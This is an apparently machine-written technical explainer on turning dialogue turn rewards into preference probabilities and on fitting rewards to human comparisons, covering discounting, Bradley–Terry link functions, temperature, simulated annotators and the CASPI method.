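# Deriving preferences between dialogues from summed rewards, compared with training a reward model on human comparisons

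## Dialogues, rewards and comparisons: the background

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person, for example to book a hotel room or answer questions. Developers often need to know which of two dialogues went better, and they usually want the answer as a probability because human judges disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. There are two common ways to get that probability. One is to give every reply a number, add up the numbers in each dialogue, and convert the two totals into the probability that a judge would prefer the first dialogue. The other is to collect comparisons from people and use them to train a model that gives each reply, or each whole conversation, a single score. Both methods draw on reinforcement learning, the study of how to train a decision-maker through numerical feedback, and on the older statistics of paired comparisons.

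### A dialogue as a sequence of decisions

Suppose a user tells a booking assistant that she needs a hotel in the city centre from Friday. The assistant asks how many nights she will stay and how much she can pay. She answers that she will stay two nights and can pay up to £100 a night. The assistant offers a double room at £85, she accepts, and the assistant books it and sends her a reference number. A turn is a user message and the system's reply to it, so this dialogue has three turns. The full sequence of turns is the trajectory, and a part of it, such as the first two turns, is a segment.

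In reinforcement learning terms, the system makes one decision per turn. The state is the conversation so far, up to and including the user's latest message, and the action is the system's reply. The next state is the same conversation with that reply and the user's response added. The system does not control the user's response. The user could have turned down the £85 room, or closed the chat window. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) models conversations this way, with the user as part of the environment. The idea is older than large language models. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011), which describes experiments with a system named NJFun, treats a dialogue as a trajectory that system actions and user responses jointly determine.

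One technical reason to keep the whole conversation in the state is that the standard theory needs the Markov property, which means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. A state that records everything the system has observed so far has this property automatically, as *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011) notes for a spoken email assistant. Such a record still leaves out what the user has in mind. For example, the hotel guest may need parking but not have thought to mention it. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, count the user's goal as part of the true state but hide it from the system. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), a hidden profile governs everything the simulated user does, including the final decision to accept or reject.

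The system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its replies. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over possible replies, given the conversation so far, and training changes that distribution.

### Reward, return and value

A reward is a number that measures how good one turn is. Developers of booking assistants and similar systems often write the rewards by hand. *Adaptive Dialog Policy Learning with Hindsight and User Modeling* (2020) describes a scheme that gives a large bonus for a successful dialogue, a large penalty for a failed one, and a small penalty for every turn. If the bonus and the large penalty are 10 and the small penalty is 1, the three turns of the hotel dialogue get rewards of −1, −1 and 10 − 1 = 9. The return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, here 7.

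Many researchers shrink later rewards before they add them up. They pick a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, and define the discounted return of a dialogue with T turns as

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

A dialogue's return is the sum of its rewards, with the first counted in full, the second multiplied by γ, the third by γ squared, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the hotel dialogue has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39. The same sum over a segment is the partial return.

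In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) explains that the discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when an interaction could go on for ever, and favours reaching rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps but 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, which suits a chat that the user may abandon at any moment. In dialogue research, *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* caps the number of turns and does not discount (γ = 1), while Feng and colleagues set γ to 0 when they trained their system, so that only the immediate reward counted and they did not need a second network to estimate future rewards.

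A discount factor that suits training may not describe how people judge dialogues. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing and robot-control programs on human comparisons of short video clips. They left discounting out of their model of the judges, which they note amounts to assuming that people don't care when things happen within a clip.

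The return is known only when the dialogue ends. The value at a given point is the average return from there onwards, taken over the replies the policy may choose and the messages users may send. Suppose the assistant knows the dates and the price limit and is about to reply. If it offers a room straight away, four users in five accept, which earns 9 on the next turn, and the fifth declines and leaves, which earns −11. Without discounting, the value at that moment is −1 + 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−11) = 4. If the policy instead has the assistant ask about parking first, and nine users in ten then accept the offer, the value rises to −1 − 1 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−11) = 5. Asking about parking is therefore the better reply, even though it earns the same immediate reward, −1, as a pointless remark.

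### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from numbers to preferences one needs a rule for how often the better item wins. The usual rule is the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed it for chess in the 1920s. Bradley came to the problem from taste testing. Paired comparisons, as Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains, are meant for experiments in which no natural measuring scale exists. Each item i has a positive strength s, and

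$$P(\text{item 1 beats item 2}) = \frac{s_1}{s_1 + s_2}$$

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four.

Bradley works through a taste test of four variants of one product, with 372 comparisons. The best-fitting strengths, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The formula gives variant 2 a probability of 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.108) = 0.83 of beating variant 1, and tasters preferred it in 112 of 140 trials, or 80%. Nobody compared variants 3 and 4, but the formula gives variant 3 a 62% chance of beating variant 4.

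Four items make six pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model needs an assumption to describe all six probabilities with only three free numbers. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, collect the principles from which one can derive the model. One is that odds multiply: if A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Another is Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative odds of two options do not depend on the other options available. Bradley reports that the model usually fits food and consumer data, and that when it doesn't, one or more of the items often has a characteristic the others lack. Two dialogues can differ in far more ways than two pork roasts, so the model's good fit to taste tests is only mild evidence that it will fit dialogues.

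Machine-learning researchers write the same model with scores that may be negative. Let each strength be the exponential of a score, s = exp(u). Substitute, then divide top and bottom by exp(u₁):

$$\frac{s_1}{s_1+s_2} = \frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1}+e^{u_2}}$$

$$= \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_1-u_2)}} = \sigma(u_1-u_2)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out both forms and describes them as an approximation of human preferences that often works well. When the score is a return, the link function that turns it into a strength is usually the exponential, though others can be used.

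### Why developers collect comparisons

If every turn came with a trustworthy reward, nobody would need to ask people which dialogue they preferred. People's ratings of dialogues, the obvious substitute, turn out to be poor data. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) examines 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon Alexa customers and a prize-winning chatbot, each rated from 1 to 5 by the customer. Customers gave 44% of the conversations the top score, but an expert who looked at 50 of these rated 27 of them 4 or lower. Amazon's own team had also found that users who gave several dialogues the same score still had a clear order of preference among them, so the ratings did not capture all of the users' preferences.

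Liang and colleagues then had two researchers compare about 400 pairs of dialogues. The two agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). They disagreed with the customers' ratings in about a third of the pairs. The disagreement rate was 45% where the ratings differed by one point and 16% where they differed by four. Some of this disagreement may be due to the judges rather than the format, since customers gave the ratings and trained researchers made the comparisons.

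Studies that collect both ratings and comparisons of the same material also favour comparisons, by varying margins. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts assessing paintings agreed more when comparing than when scoring, in all 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), on computer-generated gestures, found that people finished a page of comparisons about six seconds faster than a page of ratings. Agreement was also higher for comparisons, but it was weak in both formats (a kappa of 0.23, against 0.14 for ratings). Comparisons probably do better because raters have to apply a personal scale consistently. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), such scales differ between people, and even within one person from day to day, and careful training does not eliminate these differences.

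Comparisons are noisy as well. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days. Over 75 comparisons, they preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it shows why it is more accurate to record a preference as a probability than as a verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified evaluators of complex, high-quality answers struggle to keep their choices transitive, so they may prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. The Bradley–Terry model can account for a judge who wavers between two close replies, but it cannot represent one whose preferences are consistently circular.

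In task-oriented dialogue, evaluation comes only at the end, as Feng and colleagues stress, and developers have mostly relied on a hand-written reward for whether the system reached the goal. Such a sparse signal can train a system badly. Asking people to judge each turn instead is risky, because the merit of a reply can depend on what follows. Lang and colleagues give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks like a mistake at that turn but may be part of a sound strategy over the whole negotiation. Someone comparing two finished conversations can see how the strategy turned out.

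### From rewards to preferences, and from preferences to rewards

Developers face two different tasks here, and the tasks run in opposite directions.

Sometimes the developer knows the rewards and wants the preference. A return-based preference model is a formula that computes the preference probability from the two dialogues' summed rewards. Its inputs are the reward of every turn in both dialogues, a discount factor and a link function, with no human judgement at this stage. Suppose a second hotel dialogue takes four turns because the assistant first offers a hotel that is full. Its rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 9, so its return is 6, compared with 7 for the first dialogue. With the exponential link and no discounting, the probability that the shorter dialogue is preferred is 0.73. The developer can store that probability as a soft label or convert it into an ordinary preference label, which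 records only which dialogue won. Either way, the label holds no information about people beyond what the rewards already held, so if the reward scheme gives too much weight to speed, the label will too.

In the opposite case, the developer has the preferences and wants rewards or scores. The inputs are the texts of many pairs of dialogues or replies, a preference label for each pair, and an assumption about how scores lead to choices. Feng and colleagues look for turn rewards whose sums explain the labels, which requires dividing every dialogue into turns. A direct reward model doesn't need this division. For example, the evaluation model of Liang and colleagues maps a whole ten-turn conversation to one number and applies the logistic function to the difference between two such numbers. A general preference model also drops the separate scores and takes both items as input together.

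Christiano and colleagues derived preferences from summed rewards and trained a reward model on comparisons in the same paper, which makes the two tasks easy to confuse. Their Atari games and simulated robots came with rewards that programmers had written. The team used these rewards to build a synthetic judge that always preferred the segment with the higher summed reward. They then withheld the rewards from the learning program and fitted a new reward function to the synthetic judge's answers or, in other runs, to those of human contractors. Experiments with the synthetic judge can show how well the fitting works when the judge adds up rewards, but not whether people judge that way.

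## Computing a preference probability from two sets of rewards

In this example, a developer has a reward for every turn of two four-turn dialogues. Dialogue A's rewards are 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1, so it has a weak opening and a strong middle. Dialogue B's are 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so it opens well and gets steadily worse. The developer can use these rewards to compute the probability that a judge would prefer A in five steps.

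1. Score each turn. Hand-written rules, a trained grader or a person can supply the scores. In *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025), for example, a system that tries to work out a user's tastes gets a reward at every turn from four yes-or-no checks, among them completeness and consistency.
2. Discount. Multiply each reward by its power of γ. With γ = 1 the rewards stay as they are.
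3. Sum. Without discounting, the returns are 1.9 for A and 1.4 for B.
4. Apply the link function to each return. The exponential link gives strengths of 6.69 and 4.06. The identity link leaves the returns alone, so the strengths are 1.9 and 1.4.
5. Normalise. Divide A's strength by the sum of both strengths. A's probability of winning is 0.622 under the exponential link and 0.576 under the identity link.

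With φ for the link function and G for the return, the last two steps are

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\varphi(G_A)}{\varphi(G_A)+\varphi(G_B)}$$

When φ is the exponential, this simplifies to σ(G_A − G_B), the logistic function of the difference in returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give this version with discounting in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, and call a formula that produces preferences this way a preference generator. The same formula works for units smaller than a turn, and *TIS-DPO* (2024) applies it to the individual tokens (words or pieces of words) of a single reply.

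### What the link function means

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one item beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The identity link uses the return as the strength, so the odds on A are 1.9 to 1.4, or 1.36 to 1. The exponential link treats the return as the logarithm of the strength, so the odds on A are e^(1.9 − 1.4) to 1, or 1.65 to 1.

The identity link therefore compares returns by their ratio, and the exponential link compares them by their difference. For these small totals, the two give similar probabilities. Suppose both dialogues had also begun with excellent turns worth a total of 100, making the returns 101.9 and 101.4. The exponential link would still give 0.622, because the gap is still 0.5, but the identity link would give 0.501, because 0.5 is a tiny fraction of 100. Which link is more realistic depends on whether judges of long dialogues notice absolute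 or proportional differences in quality, and we can't tell which from the rewards.

The identity link also needs positive returns. The three-turn hotel dialogue had a return of 7. If a failed dialogue has rewards of −1, −1 and −11, its return is −13, and the identity link gives the successful dialogue a "probability" of 7 / (7 − 13), or −1.17. The error is harder to notice when both dialogues fail, because the result looks sensible. With returns of −13 and −12, the formula gives the first dialogue a probability of 13/25, or 0.52, so it favours the worse dialogue. The exponential link avoids both problems because an exponential is always positive. Developers who want to use the identity link have to keep rewards above zero. Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2021) do this in *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* by limiting each turn's reward to between 0 and 1,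 and they found that the identity link worked better than the exponential. Adding a constant to every reward would also make them positive, but it would change the ratios between returns.

### Temperature and the scale of the rewards

If the developer doubles every reward, the returns become 3.8 and 2.8. The identity link still gives 0.576 because the ratio is the same, but the exponential link moves from 0.622 to 0.731 because the gap grows from 0.5 to 1. If the developer had scored turns out of 10 instead of out of 1, the gap would be 5 and the exponential link would give 0.993, even though nobody's opinion of the dialogues would have changed.

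The usual remedy is to divide the gap by a temperature T:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{G_A-G_B}{T}\right)$$

With T = 0.5 the probability for A is 0.731, the same as if the rewards had doubled, and with T = 5 it is 0.525. Many researchers use β = 1/T instead. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for algorithms that learn from preferences, calls β the rationality constant. At β = 0 the simulated judge picks either dialogue with equal probability, and as β increases, the probability that it picks the one with the higher return approaches 1.

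Temperature can also represent random error in how the judge perceives the difference between two dialogues. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that if the perceived difference follows a logistic distribution with mean μ and scale s, the probability that it is positive is σ(μ/s). T therefore corresponds to s, the typical size of the judge's error, in the same units as the rewards. Other error distributions give other curves. Anjiabei Wang and Tesca Fitzgerald, who study how people correct robots, use the normal distribution in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026). With a noise scale of 1, their curve would give A a probability of 0.69. With a scale of 1.7, it would give 0.62, almost the same as the logistic curve at T = 1, so the size of the noise matters much more here than its shape.

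The rewards don't determine the temperature T. A developer with some human comparisons can fit it. For example, if judges split 75 to 25 on pairs whose returns differ by 0.5, T is about 0.46. Without such data, the developer has to guess T, and the probabilities are only as good as the guess, although the order of the dialogues doesn't depend on it. Knox and colleagues mostly leave T out because they are learning the rewards, and a learned reward function can take on whatever scale fits the labels. When the rewards are set first, their scale is already fixed, so T can't be left out for that reason.

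A single temperature also implies that judges almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed that a human judge answers at random 10% of the time, no matter how obvious the choice is. Under that assumption, A's probability falls from 0.622 to 0.9 × 0.622 + 0.05 = 0.610, and no dialogue can have more than a 95% chance of winning.

### How discounting changes the favourite

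B has the better first turn, but A has the better second and third turns. Discounting gives the first turn more weight relative to the others, so it favors B.

| γ | Return of A | Return of B | P(A wins), exponential link | P(A wins), identity link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.40 | 0.622 | 0.576 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 1.28 | 0.586 | 0.559 |
| 0.7 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.521 | 0.518 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.469 | 0.463 |
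| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.401 | 0.250 |

A's reward minus B's is −0.4, 0.2, 0.7 and 0 over the four turns. The discounted sum of these differences is −0.4 + 0.2γ + 0.7γ², which is zero when γ is about 0.63. A is more likely to be preferred when γ is above that value, and B when it is below. The choice of γ can therefore reverse the order, but the choice between these two links cannot, because both increase with the return.

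Under the exponential link, discounting also shrinks the totals, which has some of the same effect as raising the temperature T. If one dialogue scores 0.125 higher than another on each of four turns, its probability of being preferred is 0.622 with γ = 1 but 0.558 with γ = 0.5. A developer who changes γ should probably reconsider T as well.

Borrowing γ from a training set-up is also risky, because the best value there can depend on how clean the data are. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained language models to shop on a simulated website, using expert trajectories as winners and the models' own attempts as losers. A smaller γ gave the best results when the data included losing attempts with repeated actions and meaningless words, and a larger γ did after the researchers removed those attempts. They attribute this to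 a small γ giving less weight to the noisy later steps. Discounting is also only one way to weight turns. The system in *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* adds up its turn rewards with a separate weight for each turn, and these weights need not shrink over time.

### Dialogues of different lengths

A and B conveniently have the same length, which robotics researchers can usually arrange. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks, and Lee and colleagues compare only segments of equal length. Developers of dialogue systems have less control over length because users can end a conversation whenever they like.

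Suppose B's assistant keeps the user chatting for six more turns of filler, each worth 0.1. B's return rises from 1.4 to 2.0, which is more than A's 1.9, and A's chance of being preferred drops to 0.475. In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe this bias for written text. If every reward is positive, a longer text has a higher sum, whether or not it is better. They argue that a sum makes sense for a robot that should stay on its feet as long as possible, but the quality of a summary may not depend on its length. When rewards are mostly negative, as in booking systems that subtract 1 for every turn, the sum favours short dialogues instead.

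Averaging the rewards removes the direct effect of length. A's average is 0.475 and the longer B's is 0.2, so A is preferred again. But averages are much smaller than sums, and the exponential link is sensitive to scale, so A's probability is only 0.568. Yang and colleagues multiply each average by the mean length of the texts they are comparing. Here the mean is 7 turns, and multiplying by it raises A's probability to 0.87. For the original four-turn dialogues, the same correction restores the sums of 1.9 and 1.4 and the probability of 0.622.

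With averaging, an assistant can improve its score by stopping early. Without its last turn, dialogue A would average 0.6 instead of 0.475, even if that turn contained the booking reference. A dialogue with a single excellent reply also scores higher than a long one whose replies are all very good.

A discounted sum lies in between, because each extra turn adds less than the one before. At γ = 0.9, B needs eight turns of filler to overtake A instead of six. At γ = 0.8, B never overtakes A, because even endless filler would add only 0.205 to B's return, and A is ahead by 0.208. The drawback is that a good ending to a long conversation also counts for very little.

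Shi and colleagues combine discounting with averaging. They divide the discounted sum by the total of the discount weights:

$$\bar G = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t}{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t$$

In this formula T is the number of turns, not the temperature. They use a weighted average instead of a sum because each reward in their method equals a computable expression plus an unknown constant. A weighted average always contains exactly one copy of the constant, so the constants cancel when two trajectories are compared, but a sum contains one copy per turn, so they don't cancel if the lengths differ. In a test on simulated science experiments, a standard method without this correction got rapidly worse as the losing trajectories got longer, while theirs held up. They attribute this to the averaging, but their method also weights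 the steps differently, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

Yang and colleagues also offer a soft maximum, which depends mainly on the best turn's score, and a soft minimum, which depends mainly on the worst. The soft maximum would clearly favour A, since its best turn scored 0.9 and B's scored 0.6. The soft minimum would hardly separate them, because the worst turn of each scored 0.1. A soft minimum might suit a medical assistant, where one dangerous reply can spoil an otherwise helpful conversation.

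For a booking assistant, a sum with a small penalty per turn seems the most natural choice, since the booking has value and each turn takes up the user's time. The right choice is much less clear in open-ended chat. A sum of positive rewards increases with every additional turn, so a developer should use it only if additional turns make the conversation better.

### From a probability to a training label

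The developer can turn the probability of 0.622 for A into a training label in three ways. One is to sample, recording a win for A with probability 0.622, so that about 38 in 100 such pairs are labelled in favour of B. Another is to apply a threshold, so that A always wins because its return is higher. The third is to store 0.622 itself as a soft label.

The differences show up in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a label q and a model's predicted probability p, the usual loss is

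$$L = -\,q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

With q = 0.622, the loss is smallest when p is also 0.622, so training doesn't push the model to be more confident than the label. With a threshold, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training on this pair alone would push the model's two scores apart without limit. A threshold also discards the margin, so a win by 1.9 to 1.4 gets the same label as a win by 1.9 to 0.1. Sampled labels have the same average effect as soft ones but are noisier, and a developer needs many of them to average out the noise. If the probability is already available, there is little reason to sample except to imitate a human judge, who gives one answer at a time.

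Soft labels can also come from sources other than summed rewards. Ramachandran and colleagues score each whole dialogue with an automatic metric and use the first score divided by the sum of both as the label, so scores of 80 and 40 would give 0.67. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) mixes two kinds of label in one training set. Pairs judged by a human evaluator get q = 1 for the winner, and the remaining pairs get a probability from a model. This keeps the model's uncertainty in the data, but even a soft label of 0.9 is unreliable if the model is often wrong.

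### Simulated annotators

Researchers who test learning algorithms often want labels that are imperfect in known ways. Lee and colleagues built a simulated annotator for this purpose, which they call a teacher. It receives two segments with their true rewards and goes through four steps:

1. If neither partial return reaches a minimum, it discards the pair.
2. If the two partial returns are nearly equal, it answers 0.5.
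3. Otherwise it samples a winner from the exponential-link formula, with a chosen β and γ.
4. It then reverses the answer with a small probability ε.

By changing one setting at a time, they get six annotators. For dialogues A and B these would answer as follows.

| Annotator | Setting | Answer for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the higher sum | A |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | A in 62% of cases |
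| Mistake | Oracle, but reverses 10% of answers | A in 90% of cases |
| Skip | Oracle, but discards pairs with two low sums | A, unless the minimum is above 1.9 |
| Equal | Oracle, but calls near-ties equal | A, unless the margin for a tie is above 0.5 |
| Myopic | Oracle, but with γ = 0.9 favouring recent steps | A |

The margin for a tie should be chosen carefully because returns grow as a policy improves. *RIME* (2024), which uses the same annotators, gives the margin as 10% of the current policy's average return over a stretch of that length. If dialogues earned 1.65 on average, the margin would be 0.165, so A's lead of 0.5 would be too large for a tie.

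The myopic annotator reverses ordinary discounting. It gives the last step full weight, the step before it a weight of γ, and so on back to the start, to imitate a person who remembers the end of a clip best. With γ = 0.5, the weighted sums are 0.75 for A and 0.40 for B, so A is ahead, whereas ordinary discounting with the same γ puts B ahead. A leads under the myopic scheme for every γ above 0, since B's only advantage is in the first turn. A full description of a discounting method therefore needs to include both γ and the end of the dialogue from which the discounting starts.

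Lee and colleagues used the annotators to train two algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal annotators. On a difficult task with a four-legged walker, the skip and equal annotators were more useful than the oracle, perhaps because a forced choice teaches the algorithm to favor one clip over another that is nearly as good. Both algorithms often did badly with the mistake and stochastic annotators.

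The result for the stochastic annotator is more surprising. Both algorithms assume that preferences follow the exponential link on undiscounted sums with β = 1, which is exactly how this annotator behaves. The algorithms still performed poorly, so noisy labels can do serious damage even when the preference formula is correct. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which moves every label slightly towards 0.5, but it didn't help.

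### Preferences from value estimates

Summed rewards cover only what happened in a particular dialogue. A developer who can estimate future rewards can instead compare two possible replies at the same point by their action values. The action value, written Q, is the expected return if the system gives a certain reply now and follows its policy afterwards. In the hotel example, offering a room straight away had an action value of 4, and asking about parking first had an action value of 5. Both replies earn −1 immediately, so comparing only their immediate rewards gives a preference probability of 0.5. Applying the exponential link to the action values gives the parking question a probability of 0.73.

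*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that generates preferences from estimated action values (Q) while a program is still learning. The algorithm stores past experience and repeatedly draws a batch of 256 situations from it. For each situation, it compares the action the program chose at the time with the action chosen in the most similar stored situation. It labels the action with the higher estimated Q as preferred, then adjusts the policy to make preferred actions more likely and the others less likely.

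They compared this with soft actor-critic, a strong algorithm that learns directly from the rewards, on six simulated control tasks with five runs each. Their algorithm matched or beat it and improved more smoothly. They also proved that if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model on the true action values, minimising their preference loss leads to the same policy as soft actor-critic's own objective. The proof doesn't strictly cover the experiments, because it assumes graded probabilities and the algorithm uses a threshold, but it does show that the preferences express the rewards in another form.

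Q is itself an estimate, and a poor one early in training. Khorasani and colleagues list the resulting noise among their method's main limitations. The problem may well be worse for dialogue, because the value of a reply depends on how users will respond, and errors in predicting their responses lead to errors in the labels.

In a second experiment, they hid the rewards and simulated a panel of annotators, each of whom picks the first trajectory with probability σ(G₁ − G₂), and the majority decides the label. They intended the panel to reproduce the variability of human feedback, but the main results use 500 annotators. Taking the majority of that many votes removes most of the variability and comes close to always choosing the trajectory with the higher return. If the returns of two trajectories differ by only 0.1, a single annotator picks the better one 52.5% of the time, and a majority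 of 500 does so about 87% of the time. For a gap of 0.5, like that between A and B, the majority is practically never wrong.

### What computed labels can and cannot test

Computed labels are quick and easy to produce, and researchers can check results against the true rewards. They can therefore measure how many comparisons an algorithm needs, how well it performs when 10% of the answers are wrong, or whether it recovers a reward function hidden from it. Lee and colleagues use simulation for this reason, since nobody has access to the reward function behind real people's answers.

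As with the synthetic judge of Christiano and colleagues, the labels come from adding up rewards, so they are not evidence that people judge that way. Using more varied annotators helps only a little. Lee and colleagues concede that perhaps none of their simulated annotators matches real behaviour exactly, and even the forgetful and careless ones start from a sum of rewards.

Christiano and colleagues' runs with human judges suggest what simulated judges miss. On simulated robots, human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic ones, with one exception. On most of the Atari games, they did about as well as synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. With human labels, the program never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. These comparisons rest on a single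 human run per task. Human labels did better than synthetic ones in two cases. In the racing game Enduro, the judges tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, which helped the program learn a skill it had trouble discovering by chance. The other case was the exception among the robots, a four-legged one called Ant, whose judges were told to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the judges' version worked better.

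## Learning turn rewards whose sums reproduce the comparisons

Suppose the developer has only pairs of dialogues and a label for each pair, and wants turn rewards whose sums reproduce the labels. This is harder than deriving labels from known rewards because no label refers to a particular turn. If a dialogue that ends in a hotel booking is preferred to one that doesn't, the reason could be the question about dates, the choice of room or some earlier reply. The developer can separate the effects of these turns only by using many dialogues that share some kinds of turn and differ in others.

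### Fitting rewards to short clips

Much of the later work follows the method that Christiano and colleagues used for games and robots. Their judges watched two clips of one or two seconds each and took three to five seconds to answer. A judge could pick a clip, call the two equal (a label of 0.5), or decline to compare them, in which case the team dropped the pair. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment of each clip, and the team summed the rewards for each clip and put the sums through the exponential link to predict the preference. They trained the network to minimise the cross-entropy between these predictions and the labels, which is the loss L of the previous section added up over all comparisons.

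A label for a whole clip affects the reward of every moment in it. Let p be the predicted probability that clip 1 wins and q the label. The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward of any moment is p − q in clip 1 and q − p in clip 2. If clip 1 wins and the network had predicted 0.5, training pushes every reward in clip 1 up and every reward in clip 2 down, all equally. One comparison therefore doesn't distinguish decisive moments from unimportant ones. Differences appear over many comparisons, because the network gives similar moments similar rewards. In a dialogue, a polite goodbye occurs about as often on the winning side as on the losing side, so the pushes roughly cancel. A booking for the wrong night occurs mostly on the losing side, so training lowers its reward.

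The same mechanism gives credit to turns that accompany success without causing it. A message with a reference number appears only after a booking has gone through, so it will get a high reward even if earlier turns secured the booking. Such misplaced credit can help training. On the robot tasks, with 1,400 synthetic labels, programs learned slightly better from the fitted rewards than from the true ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitting gives positive rewards to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward, which would give the program its feedback earlier. But a fitted reward that helps training may differ from the reward a judge would have given that turn.

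The team did not discount rewards, but they say in a footnote that it would also have been reasonable to discount explicitly or to infer the judge's discount function from the data. The choice probably matters little in a two-second clip, but it could matter a lot in a 13-turn dialogue, where with γ = 0.9 the last turn would count only 28% as much as the first.

Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and matching the results with single frames would have taken many more comparisons. With very short clips, the judges spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the team chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length. Dialogues involve a similar trade-off, since a whole dialogue provides plenty of context but its one label has to be shared among all its turns.

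When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it, the fitted rewards captured only part of the goal, and the programs exploited what was missing. One learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Developers of dialogue systems often work from a fixed set of recorded conversations and can't keep asking judges about new behaviour, so they need some other source of varied dialogues.

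### CASPI: turn rewards from an automatic metric

CASPI, a method for training booking assistants, gets this variety from models that are still being trained. Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2022) describe it in the conference version of *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented Dialogue*. Their data come from MultiWOZ 2.0, a collection of 10,438 conversations in which one person played a tourist and another played a clerk at an information centre. The method learns turn rewards in six steps.

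1. Produce alternative replies. The team split the data in ten different ways and trained a small model on each split to imitate the clerk. After every pass through its training data, each model wrote replies for the dialogues it had not trained on. The early replies are poor and the later ones come closer to the clerk's. The models answer the tourist's recorded messages, so nobody reacts to the new replies.
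2. Score each resulting dialogue with an automatic metric M, which adds up three parts: Inform, for offering a suitable hotel, train or other item; Success, for supplying the details the user requested; and a multiple λ of BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording matches the human clerk's.
3. Turn each pair of scores into the soft label described earlier, μ = M₁ / (M₁ + M₂).
4. Give each turn a reward. A network reads the user's goal, the system's record of the user's requirements, and the reply (or a code for what the reply does), and outputs a number between 0 and 1.
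5. Add up the rewards over each dialogue, without discounting.
6. Compute the preference probability from the two sums with the identity link, and adjust the network to minimise the cross-entropy between that probability and μ.

Ramachandran and colleagues also define a discounted return, but they use it only later, to train the policy. The learned rewards weight the turns when the final system learns to imitate the clerks. Without these weights, pleasantries that occur in nearly every conversation take up much of the training.

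A worked label shows how much the ratio compresses differences. Suppose λ is 2 and each part of the metric runs from 0 to 100. Two dialogues both offer a suitable hotel (Inform 100) and have a BLEU score of 18. The first supplies everything the user asked for (Success 100) and the second supplies half of it (Success 50). Then M₁ = 100 + 100 + 36 = 236 and M₂ = 100 + 50 + 36 = 186, so

$$\mu = \frac{236}{236+186} = 0.559$$

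Most people would presumably choose the first dialogue nearly every time, yet the label is close to 0.5. If the second dialogue supplied none of the details, the label would rise only to 0.634. If it also failed to offer a suitable hotel, the label would be 0.868.

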